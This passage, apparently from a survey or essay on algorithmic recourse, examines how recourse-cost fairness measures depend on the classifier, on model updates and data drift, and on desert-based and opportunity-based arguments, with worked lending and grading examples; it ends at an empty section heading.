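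They tested whether one type of model is consistently less fair than another, not whether a particular lender's result would change with a different model. On the Taiwanese credit data, logistic regression left the disadvantaged group with 0.78 more features to change on average, compared with 0.15 for gradient boosting. Differences between models can be large within each dataset and still show no consistent pattern across all five. With only five datasets, the test also has little power, so a p-value of 0.058 is weak evidence that there is no effect.

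The choice among equally accurate models also affects decisions. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives a way to calculate how likely the decision about a given person is to flip between two such models. It also shows that searching these models for a fair one yields a much fairer model than picking at random. The paper studies decisions rather than recourse, but a lender could search for a small recourse gap in the same way. An analyst who sees only the chosen model would then not know how unusual its gap was.

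### What stays the same

Some comparisons do not depend on the classifier. Suppose there is one feature, the classifier accepts anyone with x ≥ t, and the cost is the size of the change. A rejected person pays t − x. For two rejected people with features x and x′, the difference in cost is

(t − x) − (t − x′) = x′ − x,

and t has dropped out. A person at 1 pays 2 more than a person at 3 under every threshold that rejects both.

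Group averages still change, because moving the threshold changes who is included in them. Suppose group A has one member at 1 and one at 7, and both members of group B are at 3.

| Threshold | Average cost, rejected in A | Average cost, rejected in B | Apparently worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | B |

At a threshold of 4, the lender accepts the person at 7, so group A's average recourse cost covers only its poorer member. At a threshold of 8, it covers both members. Counting accepted people as having zero cost, as Barrainkua and colleagues propose, doesn't prevent the reversal. The averages become 1.5 for group A and 1 for group B at the lower threshold, and remain 4 and 5 at the higher one.

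The loan applicant and her male twin show how far this kind of stability extends. If they can change only their salaries, she needs a raise of $10,000 and he needs $5,000. If the lender raises its threshold from $225,000 to $250,000, she needs $20,000 and he needs $15,000. The difference is still $5,000, but she now needs a third more than he does instead of twice as much. A fairness report that gives the ratio would show an improvement, although the lender only became stricter with everyone.

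The $5,000 difference would also stay the same under most other changes of classifier. The twin has the salary and balance that the applicant would have after a $5,000 raise, so she needs a raise $5,000 larger than the one that gets him accepted. This holds for any classifier that ignores sex, as long as it rejects both of them and would not accept her at any salary between hers and his.

The result changes if they act on their savings instead. She has to save $2,500 more than her twin when the lender multiplies the balance by five, but would have to save $6,500 more if the lender counted it only once, with a threshold that still rejected both. The difference is stable across classifiers when people act on the feature through which the protected attribute affects them, but it may change when they act on another.

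Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove a more general result about the individual gap. It has two conditions:

- The classifier uses only features that the protected attribute does not affect, either directly or through other features.
- A person and their counterfactual twin have the same actions available, at the same costs.

Under these conditions the individual gap is zero. The person and the twin have the same possible actions and the same cost function. Each action also leads to the same decision for both, because the classifier uses only features that are identical for the person and the twin before and after any action. Their minimisation problems are therefore the same and have the same minimum.

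Recourse costs can vary a great deal between classifiers that meet the conditions. Everybody may have to change twice as much under one classifier as under another, but neither will show an individual gap. Classifiers that meet the conditions are often less accurate. In the linear simulation above, X₂ is the only feature that A does not affect, and classifiers that used X₂ alone were about 67 percent accurate. The lender example has no such feature, since sex affects the salary and, through it, the balance.

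The second condition can also fail. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give the example of a group that is legally barred or socially discouraged from taking a particular job or applying for a certificate. A person and their twin could then have different recourse costs even if the classifier ignored everything that the protected attribute affects.

A verdict of unfairness can be just as stable across classifiers. In the earlier example where incomes are twice as spread out in one group, von Kügelgen and colleagues say that only a constant classifier, which approves everyone or no one, would make recourse perfectly fair. They suggest changing the incomes instead, and in a simulation they kept the classifier fixed and paid subsidies to the poorest members of the more spread-out group. This brought the two groups' average recourse costs closer together. Where no useful classifier would close a gap,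 swapping classifiers in the test will mostly confirm that the gap comes from something other than the choice of classifier.

### When the lender replaces the classifier

Acting on recourse takes time, and the lender may have a new classifier by the time someone reapplies. A person who has made all the changes the old classifier required can then have a recourse cost above zero under the new one.

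Rawal and colleagues showed in 2020 that recourse could fail when the data changed over time or between places, as König, Fokkema and colleagues recount in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025). Later work found that retraining on the same data could be enough to make it fail. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju argued from theory in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) that recourse from the then-leading methods was likely to fail after such changes. Their method, ROAR, looks for an action that still works after the worst change to the model within a set bound. They also proved a limit on how much this adds to the cost of recourse.

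However, robust recourse can widen the cost gaps between groups. Ganesh and colleagues ran 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets in which people acted on recourse from one model and then faced a replacement trained on new data. Settings in which more recourse still worked under the replacement also tended to have larger cost gaps between groups, whether or not accepted people were counted as having zero cost. The researchers attribute this to robust methods pushing people towards profiles where successful cases clearly outnumber unsuccessful ones, which in most datasets are typical of the majority group.

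They propose that lenders share the burden by choosing a replacement model that keeps earlier recourse valid. If a randomly chosen replacement would accept a person with probability p, the probability that at least one of k independently chosen candidates would accept them is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.5 and k = 10, that is 99.9 percent. The formula applies to one person at a time, but the lender has to deploy one model for everybody. In the experiments, choosing the best of 10 or 100 candidates helped most where about half of the recourse would otherwise have remained valid, and did little where almost all or almost none would have.

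#### Changes in the data with the same classifier

Recourse can also fail when the lender keeps the same classifier. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) held the classifier fixed and let the population drift. If incomes are falling, for example, a raise that would be enough today may not be enough in two years. They added artificial trends to a loan dataset and tested six versions of existing recourse methods that ignore time. At step 50 of the simulation, 78 to 92 percent of the recommended actions led to acceptance, depending on the version. By step 100, the range was 7 to 39 percent.

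The researchers' own method, which forecasts the trend, succeeded 72 percent of the time at step 100, though results varied widely between runs. On the Adult data the decline was much smaller, and one of the existing methods still succeeded 97 percent of the time. How quickly recourse expires thus depends on the trend, which the researchers chose here.

For linear classifiers, De Toni and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much a person's expected score can change between time t and a later time t + τ:

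change in score ≤ k·√d · E‖β^(t+τ) − β^t‖ + E‖x^(t+τ) − x^t‖.

Here β is the classifier's weights, x is the person's features after acting, d is the number of features, and k is a bound on the size of any weight or feature. The first term on the right reflects changes in the classifier, and the second reflects changes in the world. Because the right side is only an upper limit, it doesn't show how much each contributed in a given case. An analyst can find out more by applying the old classifier to the new data and the new classifier to the old data. If the gap between groups changes even under the old classifier, the new classifier cannot fully explain the change.

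#### Changes that recourse itself causes

People who follow recourse advice can also change the next classifier. König and colleagues describe an employer whose model uses a master's degree or a busy GitHub account to predict who will be a good software engineer. If the employer advises rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, some will use tools that generate activity automatically. Activity then stops being a sign of skill, the retrained model gives it less weight, and applicants who followed the advice may be rejected again. A master's degree teaches people something, so it is more likely to remain a useful predictor.

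König and colleagues tested this on several artificial datasets and one real dataset about college grades. They retrained each model on data, a third of which came from people who had acted on recourse. For the college data, the acceptance rate among those people fell by nearly 80 percent under two standard recourse methods, one based on distance and one on causal cost. It did not fall under a method that recommends only actions that make people better qualified. The researchers had deliberately made it easier to change a symptom of being qualified than a cause, so the drop shows what can happen when gaming the model is the easier option.

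Even good advice can fail. In another example, the model rejects only people who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, and these people tend to be less able to work independently. If they all get degrees, the average applicant with a degree becomes less qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree but no GitHub activity.

#### Making a fairness criterion survive updates

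Most of this work is about whether an individual's recourse remains valid after the model is updated. Kayastha (2025), in a research summary for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, points out that updates can also undo a fairness guarantee between groups. Kayastha proposes "robust equal improvability", which requires the share of people who can successfully improve to stay about equal across groups even under the worst-case update.

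Suppose again that everyone in one group resembles P, everyone in the other resembles Q, and the lender might switch between any of the three rules. If people can make changes with a cost of up to 1, the rule x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4 passes the ordinary test, because everyone in both groups can succeed. It fails the robust test, because if the lender switched to the x₁ rule, Q's group could still succeed but P's group could not. If people can make changes with a cost of up to 2, everyone can succeed under all three rules, so the rule passes both tests. As with Jabbari's models, the classifier matters most when people can make only small changes.

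## When dependence on the classifier is a fault and when it is wanted

Nguyen and colleagues treat it as a defect that recourse cost changes with the classifier. Whether they are right depends on what the measure is for. It is a defect if the measure is meant to credit people for what they have done, because the lender should not be able to alter that credit. But a measure used to judge the lender's system has to change with the system, or it would never show an improvement.

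### The argument from desert

Philosophers use "desert" for what people are owed because of what they have done or what they are like. Suppose people deserve better treatment for having worked harder. If the loan applicant saved her $25,000 over six years, her desert depends on the effort she made in those years. A higher threshold changes how much more she must save, but not how deserving she is.

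Nguyen and colleagues come close to stating their objection in these terms. They follow the philosopher Olivier Massin, who understands effort as a force exerted against a resistance. They add that someone who grew up poor and still raised their income shows virtue and merits praise. Both the force and the resistance lie in that person's past, so no lender can change them.

Required effort can even be higher for the person who has made less effort so far. Suppose two people each earn $75,000 and started with no savings. One has saved $25,000 and needs another $5,000 for a favorable decision, while the other has saved $5,000 and needs another $25,000. Treating recourse cost as a measure of past effort would credit the second person with five times as much effort as the first, although the second has saved only a fifth as much.

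A lender could also improve its reported fairness without changing any decision. In the example with P and Q, replacing the x₁ rule with the rule on the sum removes the gap in recourse cost, although the lender still refuses both applicants and neither has done anything new.

### Why a fairness verdict should respond to the system

One reply is that a fairness criterion for decisions is supposed to evaluate the decision system, so it should depend on the classifier. Demographic parity, for example, requires equal acceptance rates across groups. A lender that accepts 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women fails this criterion, but it passes if a new classifier accepts half of each group. This change in result is not a fault in the criterion, even though the applicants' pasts are the same.

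The other familiar criteria also depend on the classifier. At a threshold of $225,000, the lender refuses a woman whose total is $215,000 but would accept her counterfactual twin. At $250,000 it would refuse both, so this pair would no longer violate counterfactual fairness. In Dwork's test, a new classifier can change how differently it treats two people even if the distance between them stays fixed.

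On this view, the gap between P and Q closes for a good reason. P's past is the same, but P's options are better, because P needs a change of only 1 under the new rule instead of 2 under the old one.

The complaint about manipulation is stronger when nobody's options improve. For example, a higher loan threshold can shrink the ratio between the raise the applicant needs and the raise her twin needs, even though neither is better off. This is a good reason to report the costs themselves alongside any gap or ratio, but a weaker reason for leaving the classifier out of the measure.

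What people can still do also matters, regardless of what they deserve. Someone who inherited $25,000 did nothing to earn it, but still has an interest in knowing how to get a loan. *From Explanation to Recommendation* takes its ethical standards for recourse from the capability approach, which judges social arrangements by what people are actually able to do and be. Under that approach, we can criticise a system for leaving people no way to improve their situation, even if we don't know how hard they have tried.

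### Recourse as a robust good

*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) makes the fullest case for valuing recourse in this way. It starts from the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a robust good, which provides some benefit across a range of circumstances. Friendship is an example, because a friend would still favour you if things were somewhat different. Likewise, a person who has recourse can get harmful decisions reversed across a range of circumstances, not just once by luck.

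They argue that people need this security to make long-term plans and to have reason to trust institutions. Someone refused a car loan may lose their job because they can't drive to it, and then be unable to support their family. In a New Jersey study they cite, 42 percent of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs, and 45 percent of those could not find another. The argument doesn't depend on whether anyone deserved the loan or the licence.

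Pettit's kind of robustness requires recourse to hold in situations that differ only slightly from the actual one. A new model seems to be such a situation, since lenders retrain their models routinely. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of a student who learns the grade average needed to enter a computer science course and retakes some classes to reach it, but the cut-off rises before she finishes. They conclude that recourse has to allow for such changes if people are to plan around it.

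They suggest borrowing one of two legal rules:

- **No retroactive penalties.** United States law does not let a new law disadvantage an accused person retroactively. Similarly, a recommendation would stay valid either forever or until a stated expiry date. If the lender told the applicant to save another $5,000 and then raised its threshold to $250,000, she would still get the loan with $30,000 in the bank. A new applicant on her salary would need $35,000.
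- **The milder rule.** Under the European principle of *lex mitior*, the more lenient of the old and new rules applies. If the lender instead lowered its threshold to $215,000, the applicant would need to save only $3,000. Where neither rule is clearly stricter, as with the x₁ and x₂ rules, people could choose which one to be judged by.

Under either rule, a lender that became stricter because more borrowers were defaulting would have to make some loans that it expects to lose money on. An expiry date limits that loss.

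König (2021) also wants lenders to be able to honour a recommendation once someone has acted on it, and adds that the action should improve the outcome being predicted as well as the prediction. This aim differs from Nguyen and colleagues' demand that the recourse cost never change. An applicant who needs $5,000 under one model and $6,000 under the next has recourse under both. A constant cost, moreover, would not guarantee recourse. Suppose the lender asks P for one more unit of x₂, P supplies it, and the lender then switches to a rule that requires one more unit of x₁. P's recourse cost was 1 at the start and is 1 again now, but P followed the first recommendation and is still rejected.

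### Using recourse to design a model

Developers can also use recourse cost while building a classifier, but only because it depends on the classifier. Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce a loss. If E(x) describes only a person's past, then ∂E/∂θ = 0, so adding E to the loss as a separate term does not change what the model learns. Recourse cost depends on θ, so a developer can try to reduce it during training.

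Boxer and Neill (2025) train classifiers in this way in *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*. They worry that giving rejected people a list of things to change implies that those people bear all the responsibility. They think designers share it, because the choice of model determines what people can achieve.

Their simulated mortgage data also show the danger of training for a single recourse measure. A classifier trained to be accurate and to equalise men's and women's average recourse costs still treated men and women very differently.

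| Outcome | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified people approved | 0% | 18% |
| Qualified people refused | 90% | 70% |

Women were also less likely to have any recourse. The share with an available recommendation was 30 percent lower for women among unqualified applicants and 24 percent lower among qualified ones. An average cost leaves out people without recourse, so the training objective did not reward giving them any.

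Boxer and Neill's method uses a measure of burden that covers the whole population, including people the classifier accepts and people with no recourse. It trains classifiers for accessible recourse, fair predictions and fair recourse costs at the same time. In three data settings, its recommendations were more widely available and had lower recourse costs than those of the benchmark methods. The applicants' histories were the same for every classifier, so a measure of past effort alone could not have distinguished these models.

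### Effort towards a moving cut-off

A measure can be about both the past and the classifier. Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) propose one in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*. Substantive equality of opportunity requires that the same rule apply to everyone and that people have had a fair chance to become qualified. The version Bell and colleagues use is meant to offset disadvantages outside a person's control while rewarding effort. Following the economist John Roemer, it compares people only with others from similar circumstances.

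They imagine two students, Anne and Dawn, who apply to a school's gifted programme. Anne starts just below the cut-off and Dawn far below it. Both work hard and improve a great deal. Anne gets in on her next attempt, while the programme turns Dawn down three more times.

Their main measure, effort-to-recourse, is the average total effort of people who were once rejected and have now succeeded:

ETR(P) = (1/|D|) · Σ c(x_i, x_{i+1}), summed over every member of D and every step i up to now.

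D is the set of people in group P who have just succeeded after an earlier rejection, and c is the cost of each change they made. Bell and colleagues divide the disadvantaged group's figure by the advantaged group's, and suggest that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 could be acceptable. A companion measure, time-to-recourse, is the number of rounds people needed before they succeeded.

In the simulations, people compete for a fixed number of places, so the cut-off can rise as others improve. Suppose Anne starts 2 points below the cut-off, Dawn starts 10 points below, and both gain 3 points a term.

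| Cut-off | Anne's total effort | Dawn's total effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Rises by 1 point a term | 3 | 15 | 5 |

Dawn starts from the same place and works at the same rate in both rows, but in the second she has to work for an extra term because her rivals have raised the standard. Every point of effort in the table is work a student actually did, yet the ratio depends on the selection system and on who else applies.

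The measure leaves out people who never succeed, which would include Dawn if she gave up after her third reapplication. Bell and colleagues report that adding these people's wasted effort did not change their findings, but it could matter a good deal where many disadvantaged people give up.

### When the population is the source of the gap

A verdict that depends on the classifier can still mislead people into blaming the classifier. In the earlier example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, incomes are twice as spread out in one group as in the other. The bank issues credit cards to everyone above the cut-off, and those are exactly the people who qualify, so it makes no mistakes. It approves half of each group, yet the people it refuses are on average 0.80 further below the cut-off in the group with the wider spread.

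Only a constant classifier would remove this gap, but the bank could shrink it to 0.27 by raising its cut-off to 3. An auditor who looked only at the gap would count this as an improvement, even though the bank would then refuse 93 percent of the wider group and 99.9 percent of the other.

The subsidy that von Kügelgen and colleagues propose changes people's incomes instead. It pays s = 1.5 to everyone in the wider group whose background factor U is below a threshold t = −0.75. Income in that group is 2U, so those people start more than 1.5 below the cut-off. The payment therefore lifts no one over it, and every decision stays the same. About 45 percent of the group's refused members receive the money. The group's average shortfall falls from 1.60 to 0.92, which cuts the gap between the groups from 0.80 to 0.12.

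The researchers describe the required effort as now equal in both groups, but on these figures a small difference remains. They compared several thresholds and found that this one reduced the gap most and required the most subsidy. A larger reduction requires more subsidy because each unit of subsidy reduces somebody's shortfall by one unit.

The averages also hide a change in who is closer to the cut-off. A person who was 1.52 below it ends up 0.02 below, while someone who was 1.48 below gets nothing and is now much further away. Giving every refused person in the wider group half of their shortfall would avoid this and close the gap completely, but it would take about 0.80 per refused person instead of 0.68.

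The example suggests a way to decide whether the lender is at fault. If another classifier of similar accuracy would narrow the gap without making everyone's recourse harder, the lender should have to defend its choice. If no useful classifier would, the cause is probably in the population, and forcing the lender to change its model penalizes it for a problem it did not create. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose a related check. They would set an upper limit on what a recommendation can reasonably require of someone, and treat a large number of cases above the limit as a sign that deeper reforms are needed.

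The subsidy also reduces the effort required to get the card without changing anyone's past effort. That is welcome if the aim is to give people an opportunity, but irrelevant if the aim is to reward past effort.

### Does effort deserve a reward?

The argument from desert assumes that effort deserves a reward, which some philosophers dispute. *Justice for grasshoppers* (Lipshitz and Harel Ben Shahar, 2025) criticises the "effort principle", which holds that people who expend much effort deserve to earn more than people who expend little. Defenders often base this principle on a more basic claim, that people deserve income for what they are morally responsible for, for what they contribute, or as compensation for the burdens of their work. Lipshitz and Harel Ben Shahar argue that the effort principle follows from none of these, and that the intuitions in its favour can be explained without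 it.

The difficulty is easiest to see with contribution. A clumsy baker may work twice as hard as a skilled one and produce half as much bread. If rewards are for contribution, the skilled baker deserves more.

Wu (2022), in *Desert*, defends the opposing view that people deserve income for their contribution or their effort. A standard objection is that nobody deserves their inborn talents or their starting place in society, and that these help determine how much effort a person can make. Wu answers that making the effort is what matters, however able a person is to make it. On this view, the applicant who saved for six years deserves credit for saving, even if she was lucky to have parents who taught her how.

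Wu also draws on the philosopher James Rachels, who holds that desert matters because recognising it gives people power over their own fates. In Wu's example, a farmer named Jake asked two neighbours for help with last year's harvest. B helped and A declined. When both ask for help this year, Jake has more reason to help B. If people generally return help in this way, anyone can secure future help by giving it now. Wu allows that other considerations can outweigh desert, for instance if A would otherwise lose his farm.

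The example supports rewarding B, but it less clearly supports rewarding effort, because B's claim to a reward rests on having helped Jake. If B had worked slowly and tired himself out, Jake would hardly have owed him twice as much.

Rachels's reason also makes desert and recourse more alike than the dispute suggests. People have power over their fates only if they know in advance what will count and can rely on it later. If a lender promises an applicant a loan if she saves another $5,000, and then refuses her after she has saved it, the lender wrongs her on both this account of desert and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's account of recourse.

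Even if Wu is right about income, the argument needs a further step to apply to loans or bail. A lender expects to be repaid, and a hard-working borrower may still be unable to repay. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that giving a credit card to someone who cannot pay the bills may harm that person as well as the bank. Effort might predict repayment, but then the lender has a reason to count it whether or not it deserves a reward.

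The criticism weakens the claim that a fair lender must take into account how hard someone has worked. It does not refute the narrower claim that "effort" is a poor name for recourse cost, because how hard someone has worked is a fact about their past even if it earns them nothing.

### Model-agnostic inputs and model-agnostic verdicts

The desert argument and the reply to it are compatible because they concern different parts of a fairness test. The desert argument supports using an input that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as a measure of what people have done. It gives no reason to want a verdict on fairness that stays the same whichever classifier the lender uses.

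Nguyen and colleagues' results illustrate the combination. They calculated past effort for 704 households in a Federal Reserve survey, then tested whether three models gave similar risk scores to households with similar effort and income. A score of 1 on this test means that no pair violated it.

| Model | Fairness score |
|---|---|
| XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees) | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 |
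| Random forest | 0.91 |

The households' effort was the same in every row, but the verdict depended on the model. Nguyen and colleagues present this dependence as useful because it lets an auditor identify which model is fairer.

A fixed input does not prevent manipulation either. A model that gave every household the same risk score would get a perfect 1, even if its predictions were useless.

Recourse cost's dependence on the classifier is wanted when an auditor is judging recourse cost itself, for example by checking whether a lender makes women do more than men to reverse a refusal. It is a fault when the auditor uses recourse cost as the fixed description of a person against which to judge the lender's decisions, because the standard then depends partly on the lender's own classifier.

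## How to measure required effort without the classifier

To measure required effort, an analyst has to decide what result the effort must reach. Recourse cost uses the classifier's decision boundary as this endpoint. An analyst who leaves out the classifier needs another endpoint, and the measure then depends on that one instead. It could be based on the outcomes recorded in a dataset, a person's real chance of a good outcome, or the boundaries of many classifiers at once. A less ambitious option is to keep the boundary and look for a better cost function.

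### Recorded outcomes instead of decisions

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness through Equality of Effort*, ask how far one feature would have to change before a good outcome became likely enough. Their data give each person's protected attribute, a feature T such as education or a credit score, some other characteristics, and an outcome Y that is 1 if good and 0 if bad. Y_i(t) is the outcome person i would have if T were set to t. For a chosen probability γ, the person's target is

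Ψ_i(γ) = the smallest t for which E[Y_i(t)] ≥ γ,

and the minimum effort is Ψ_i(γ) − t_i, where t_i is the person's present value of T.

Nobody can observe the same person at several values of T, so Huang and colleagues borrow from situation testing, a legal technique for detecting discrimination. They find people similar to person i, split them by the protected attribute, and estimate each group's chance of a good outcome at every value of T. Effort is equal for person i if both groups have the same target.

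One case is a woman in the Adult dataset who has the lowest of five education levels. The good outcome is a high income.

| Education level | Similar men | Similar women |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (up to 6th grade) | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1 (7th to 10th grade) | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 2 (11th grade to high school diploma) | 18.8% | 9.6% |
| 3 (some college or an associate degree) | 50.1% | 31.7% |
| 4 (bachelor's degree or higher) | 81.3% | 66.9% |

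With γ = 0.5, she has to climb four levels, while similar men have to climb three. This calculation doesn't use the classifier, but the result depends heavily on γ. The men at level 3 exceed 50 percent by only a tenth of a percentage point, so at γ = 0.51 everyone needs level 4 and the gap disappears. At γ = 0.7 the men still need level 4, but no level is enough for the women. Huang and colleagues suggest averaging the gap over a range of γ, which makes the result less sensitive to small changes in γ but doesn't help when no level is enough.

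The target also depends on the estimation method. For the whole dataset and γ = 0.7, a structural causal model and a regression both put the target at level 3 for men and level 4 for women. A third method, which reweights people to make the education groups comparable, never puts women above 48.5 percent, so they have no target. The methods assume that no unrecorded factor affects both education and income.

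Another limitation of the whole-dataset comparison is that it uses only the targets and ignores where people start. If the women already had more schooling than the men, a higher target would not necessarily leave them with more to do.

Huang and colleagues say that their criterion "does not consider the model predictions". Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless group it with recourse measures, which they describe as relating changes in features to a probability that a model predicts. That description fits the measures of Gupta and colleagues and of von Kügelgen and colleagues, but it fits Huang and colleagues' criterion only if "model" means the analyst's own estimate of the outcome, not the classifier under examination. If a lender replaced its classifier, the woman's minimum effort would still be four levels. The measure is therefore model-agnostic in the sense Nguyen and colleagues want,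 but it doesn't meet their other requirement, that effort depend only on a person's own history.

#### When the outcome is an old decision

The measure is less independent of the classifier if Y is itself a decision. Huang and colleagues introduce Y as "a decision attribute such as loan". Suppose the data are past decisions by the lender that refused the applicant with $25,000 in savings, made at its original threshold of $30,000. Her chance of approval is then 0 with savings below $30,000 and 1 at or above that amount. Her minimum effort is therefore $5,000 for every γ above zero, which equals her recourse cost under the lender's classifier.

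If the lender then raises its threshold to $250,000, her recourse cost doubles, but the measure based on the old data stays at $5,000. It stays the same only because the data are out of date, and it will change once they include the new decisions.

Income is a safer outcome to use because no lender decides it. Repayment would be closer to what a lender cares about, but lenders learn whether people repay only if they lent to them, so an earlier decision rule still determines whose outcomes are recorded.

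Huang and colleagues also propose repairing the dataset by generating new outcomes so that both groups have the same targets. In the Adult data, this brought the average difference between men's and women's chances to −0.01, whereas a method designed for equal acceptance rates left it at 0.26. The repair changes the training data, so a lender would still have to check the recourse costs of any classifier trained on it.

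#### How the classifier came back

The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) considers reliance on a single feature T the main limitation of this approach, because one feature rarely captures the whole disparity between groups. The approach also gives every step the same weight regardless of the effort it takes, so finishing high school counts as much as finishing a degree.

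*Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler, 2022) fixes both problems. It lets several features change at once, follows the effects through a causal model, and can weight each feature differently. But it replaces the condition E[Y_i(t)] ≥ γ with the requirement that the classifier's decision flip. Its "minimal effort" is causal recourse cost, averaged over the refused people near a given person.

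One measure is the protected group's average recourse cost divided by the other group's. On the German credit data, with sex as the protected attribute, this ratio was about 3 when each person was compared with the nearest fifth of the dataset, and about 1.3 when compared with everyone. A second measure is the difference between the groups in the share of people who have any recourse.

Each of these costs is the cost of reaching the decision boundary of a single logistic regression. "Equality of effort" therefore refers to two different measures in this literature, only one of which depends on the classifier. Raimondi and colleagues' improvements, which are the use of several features and a proper cost function, didn't need the classifier, because they work just as well with a real outcome as the target.

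### Aiming at real improvement

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, combine these elements. They distinguish acceptance, which changes the decision, from improvement, which changes the condition the model is supposed to predict. Their example is a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. Cough drops may hide a visitor's symptoms and get them in, but they don't make infection less likely, as something like a vaccination does.

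Their method looks for the action a that solves

min cost(a; x), subject to P(Y_post = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ̄.

Y_post is the person's true outcome after taking the action, such as whether they repay, and γ̄ is the confidence the analyst requires. This is causal recourse with the classifier's decision replaced by the true outcome. If every action has some cost, the solution changes only features that cause the outcome, because changing any other feature would add cost without affecting the outcome.

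The method is hard to apply because the analyst has to know so much. The individual version needs a full structural causal model that includes the outcome. A less demanding version needs only the causal diagram, provided that no hidden factor affects more than one of the variables. It estimates the action's effect among people who share the features that the action does not affect. For a vaccination, these features might include postcode but not symptoms, so the estimate describes people in that postcode more than it describes the individual.

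A prediction also enters the individual version, because nobody knows what the applicant's outcome would be without the action. König and colleagues handle this by weighting the two possibilities. Suppose 20 percent of people with her record would repay. Suppose also that a training course would give her a 95 percent chance of repaying if she is one of them and a 60 percent chance if she isn't. Her chance after the course is

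0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67.

With γ̄ = 0.7 the course is not enough. The 20 percent is meant to come from the best possible predictor, which depends on the population and doesn't change when a lender changes its model. In practice someone has to estimate this figure, and the lender's own model is the obvious tool. If the estimate from that model were 40 percent, the result would be 0.74 and the course would pass. The measure is model-agnostic by definition, but a careless estimate can make it depend on the classifier again.

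König and colleagues tested the method on simulated and partly simulated data where they knew the true causal equations. In a version of the earlier GitHub example, standard recourse methods recommended only that applicants polish their profiles, and almost none of them became better programmers. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience. This took more effort, but other models of similar accuracy nearly always accepted the people who did it, and were unlikely to accept those who had followed the standard advice.

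Improvement also guarantees a minimum chance of acceptance if the decision-maker's predictions remain accurate after people act and it accepts anyone with a score above t. That minimum is (γ − t)/(1 − t), where γ is the chance of a good outcome after the action. With t = 0.5, it is 90 percent for γ = 0.95 but only 50 percent for γ = 0.75.

König and colleagues admit that complete causal models are rarely available and that the outcome can be vague, as in hiring. Two employers who disagree about what makes a good programmer would measure different amounts of required effort for the same applicant.

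The larger drawback for a fairness audit is that this measure misses the classifier's mistakes. If a lender refuses an applicant who already has a 95 percent chance of repaying, the measure puts her required effort at zero because she needs no improvement, although her recourse cost may be high. König and colleagues similarly note that advice on how to improve doesn't help someone contest a model's rejection if it was based on a spurious association with their country of origin.

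The method is designed to advise people, not to compare groups. An analyst could still average its costs by group to measure how much harder it is for one group to become qualified. That is worth knowing, but a gap would reflect schools, wages or health care more than the lender.

### Pricing a change by rank within a group

The cost functions in the earlier sections don't depend on the classifier. Most of them also don't depend on who makes the change, so a $10,000 raise has the same cost for a woman and a man. *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi, 2019) uses Roemer's theory of equal opportunity to calculate the cost of the raise differently for each group.

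Roemer (2002) separates circumstances, for which people are not responsible, from effort, for which they are. Opportunities are equal when a person's final condition depends, as far as possible, only on their effort. *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2013) describes the debate that led to the theory, in which critics objected that making everyone equally well off fails to hold people responsible for their choices.

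But circumstances also affect effort. If girls in some town have to look after their siblings, they will study less than boys, and it would be odd to hold them responsible for the whole difference. Roemer therefore sorts people into types, each with roughly the same circumstances, and measures a person's effort by their rank within their type. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) gives the example of ranking applicants by years of education among applicants of the same gender. By this measure, a woman with 12 years of schooling and a man with 14 have made the same effort if each has more schooling than 70 percent of their own group.

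Roemer's ranks describe effort that people have already made. Heidari and colleagues turn them into a price for future changes. For a feature where more is better, moving from x to x′ costs a member of group s

max{0, Q_s(x′) − Q_s(x)},

where Q_s(x) is the rank of the value x within group s. They average this over the features. The cost of a raise is therefore the share of one's own group that one overtakes. Suppose salaries look like this:

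| Salary | Women earning no more than this | Men earning no more than this |
|---|---|---|
| $70,000 | 40% | 30% |
| $80,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $90,000 | 90% | 60% |

A raise from $70,000 to $90,000 costs a woman 0.5 and a man 0.3, although the sum of money is the same.

The effort assigned to a given change doesn't depend on any classifier, but the classifier still determines which change someone needs to make. If a lender requires a salary of $80,000, a woman earning $70,000 needs an effort of 0.1 and a man earning the same needs 0.2, so the rule is harder on men. Raising the requirement to $90,000 makes it harder on women.

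Heidari and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in data on 649 students at two Portuguese schools. They trained a neural network, a linear regression and a decision tree to predict final grades, then measured how much men and women could raise their predicted grades with a given amount of effort. Different models disadvantaged different groups. When they measured the effort needed for a given rise in the predicted grade, the linear model was unfair to men, unfair to women or perfectly fair, depending on the size of the rise.

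To avoid choosing an amount, they propose comparing the most each group can gain after subtracting effort from reward. But this subtracts ranks from grade points, so somebody has to decide how many points a rank is worth.

An appendix to the paper illustrates the difference between the effort each change takes and the amount of change needed. Two linear models predicted grades about equally well, with average errors of 2.03 and 2.05 points on a 20-point scale. The first used only features that students can change, while the second also used features such as their parents' education. Heidari and colleagues write that "effort is independent of the model", and an extra unit of study time takes the same effort under both. But it raised the predicted grade about four times as much under the first model. Their measure of unfairness was 0.043 for the first model and 0.532 for the second.

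#### What the price depends on

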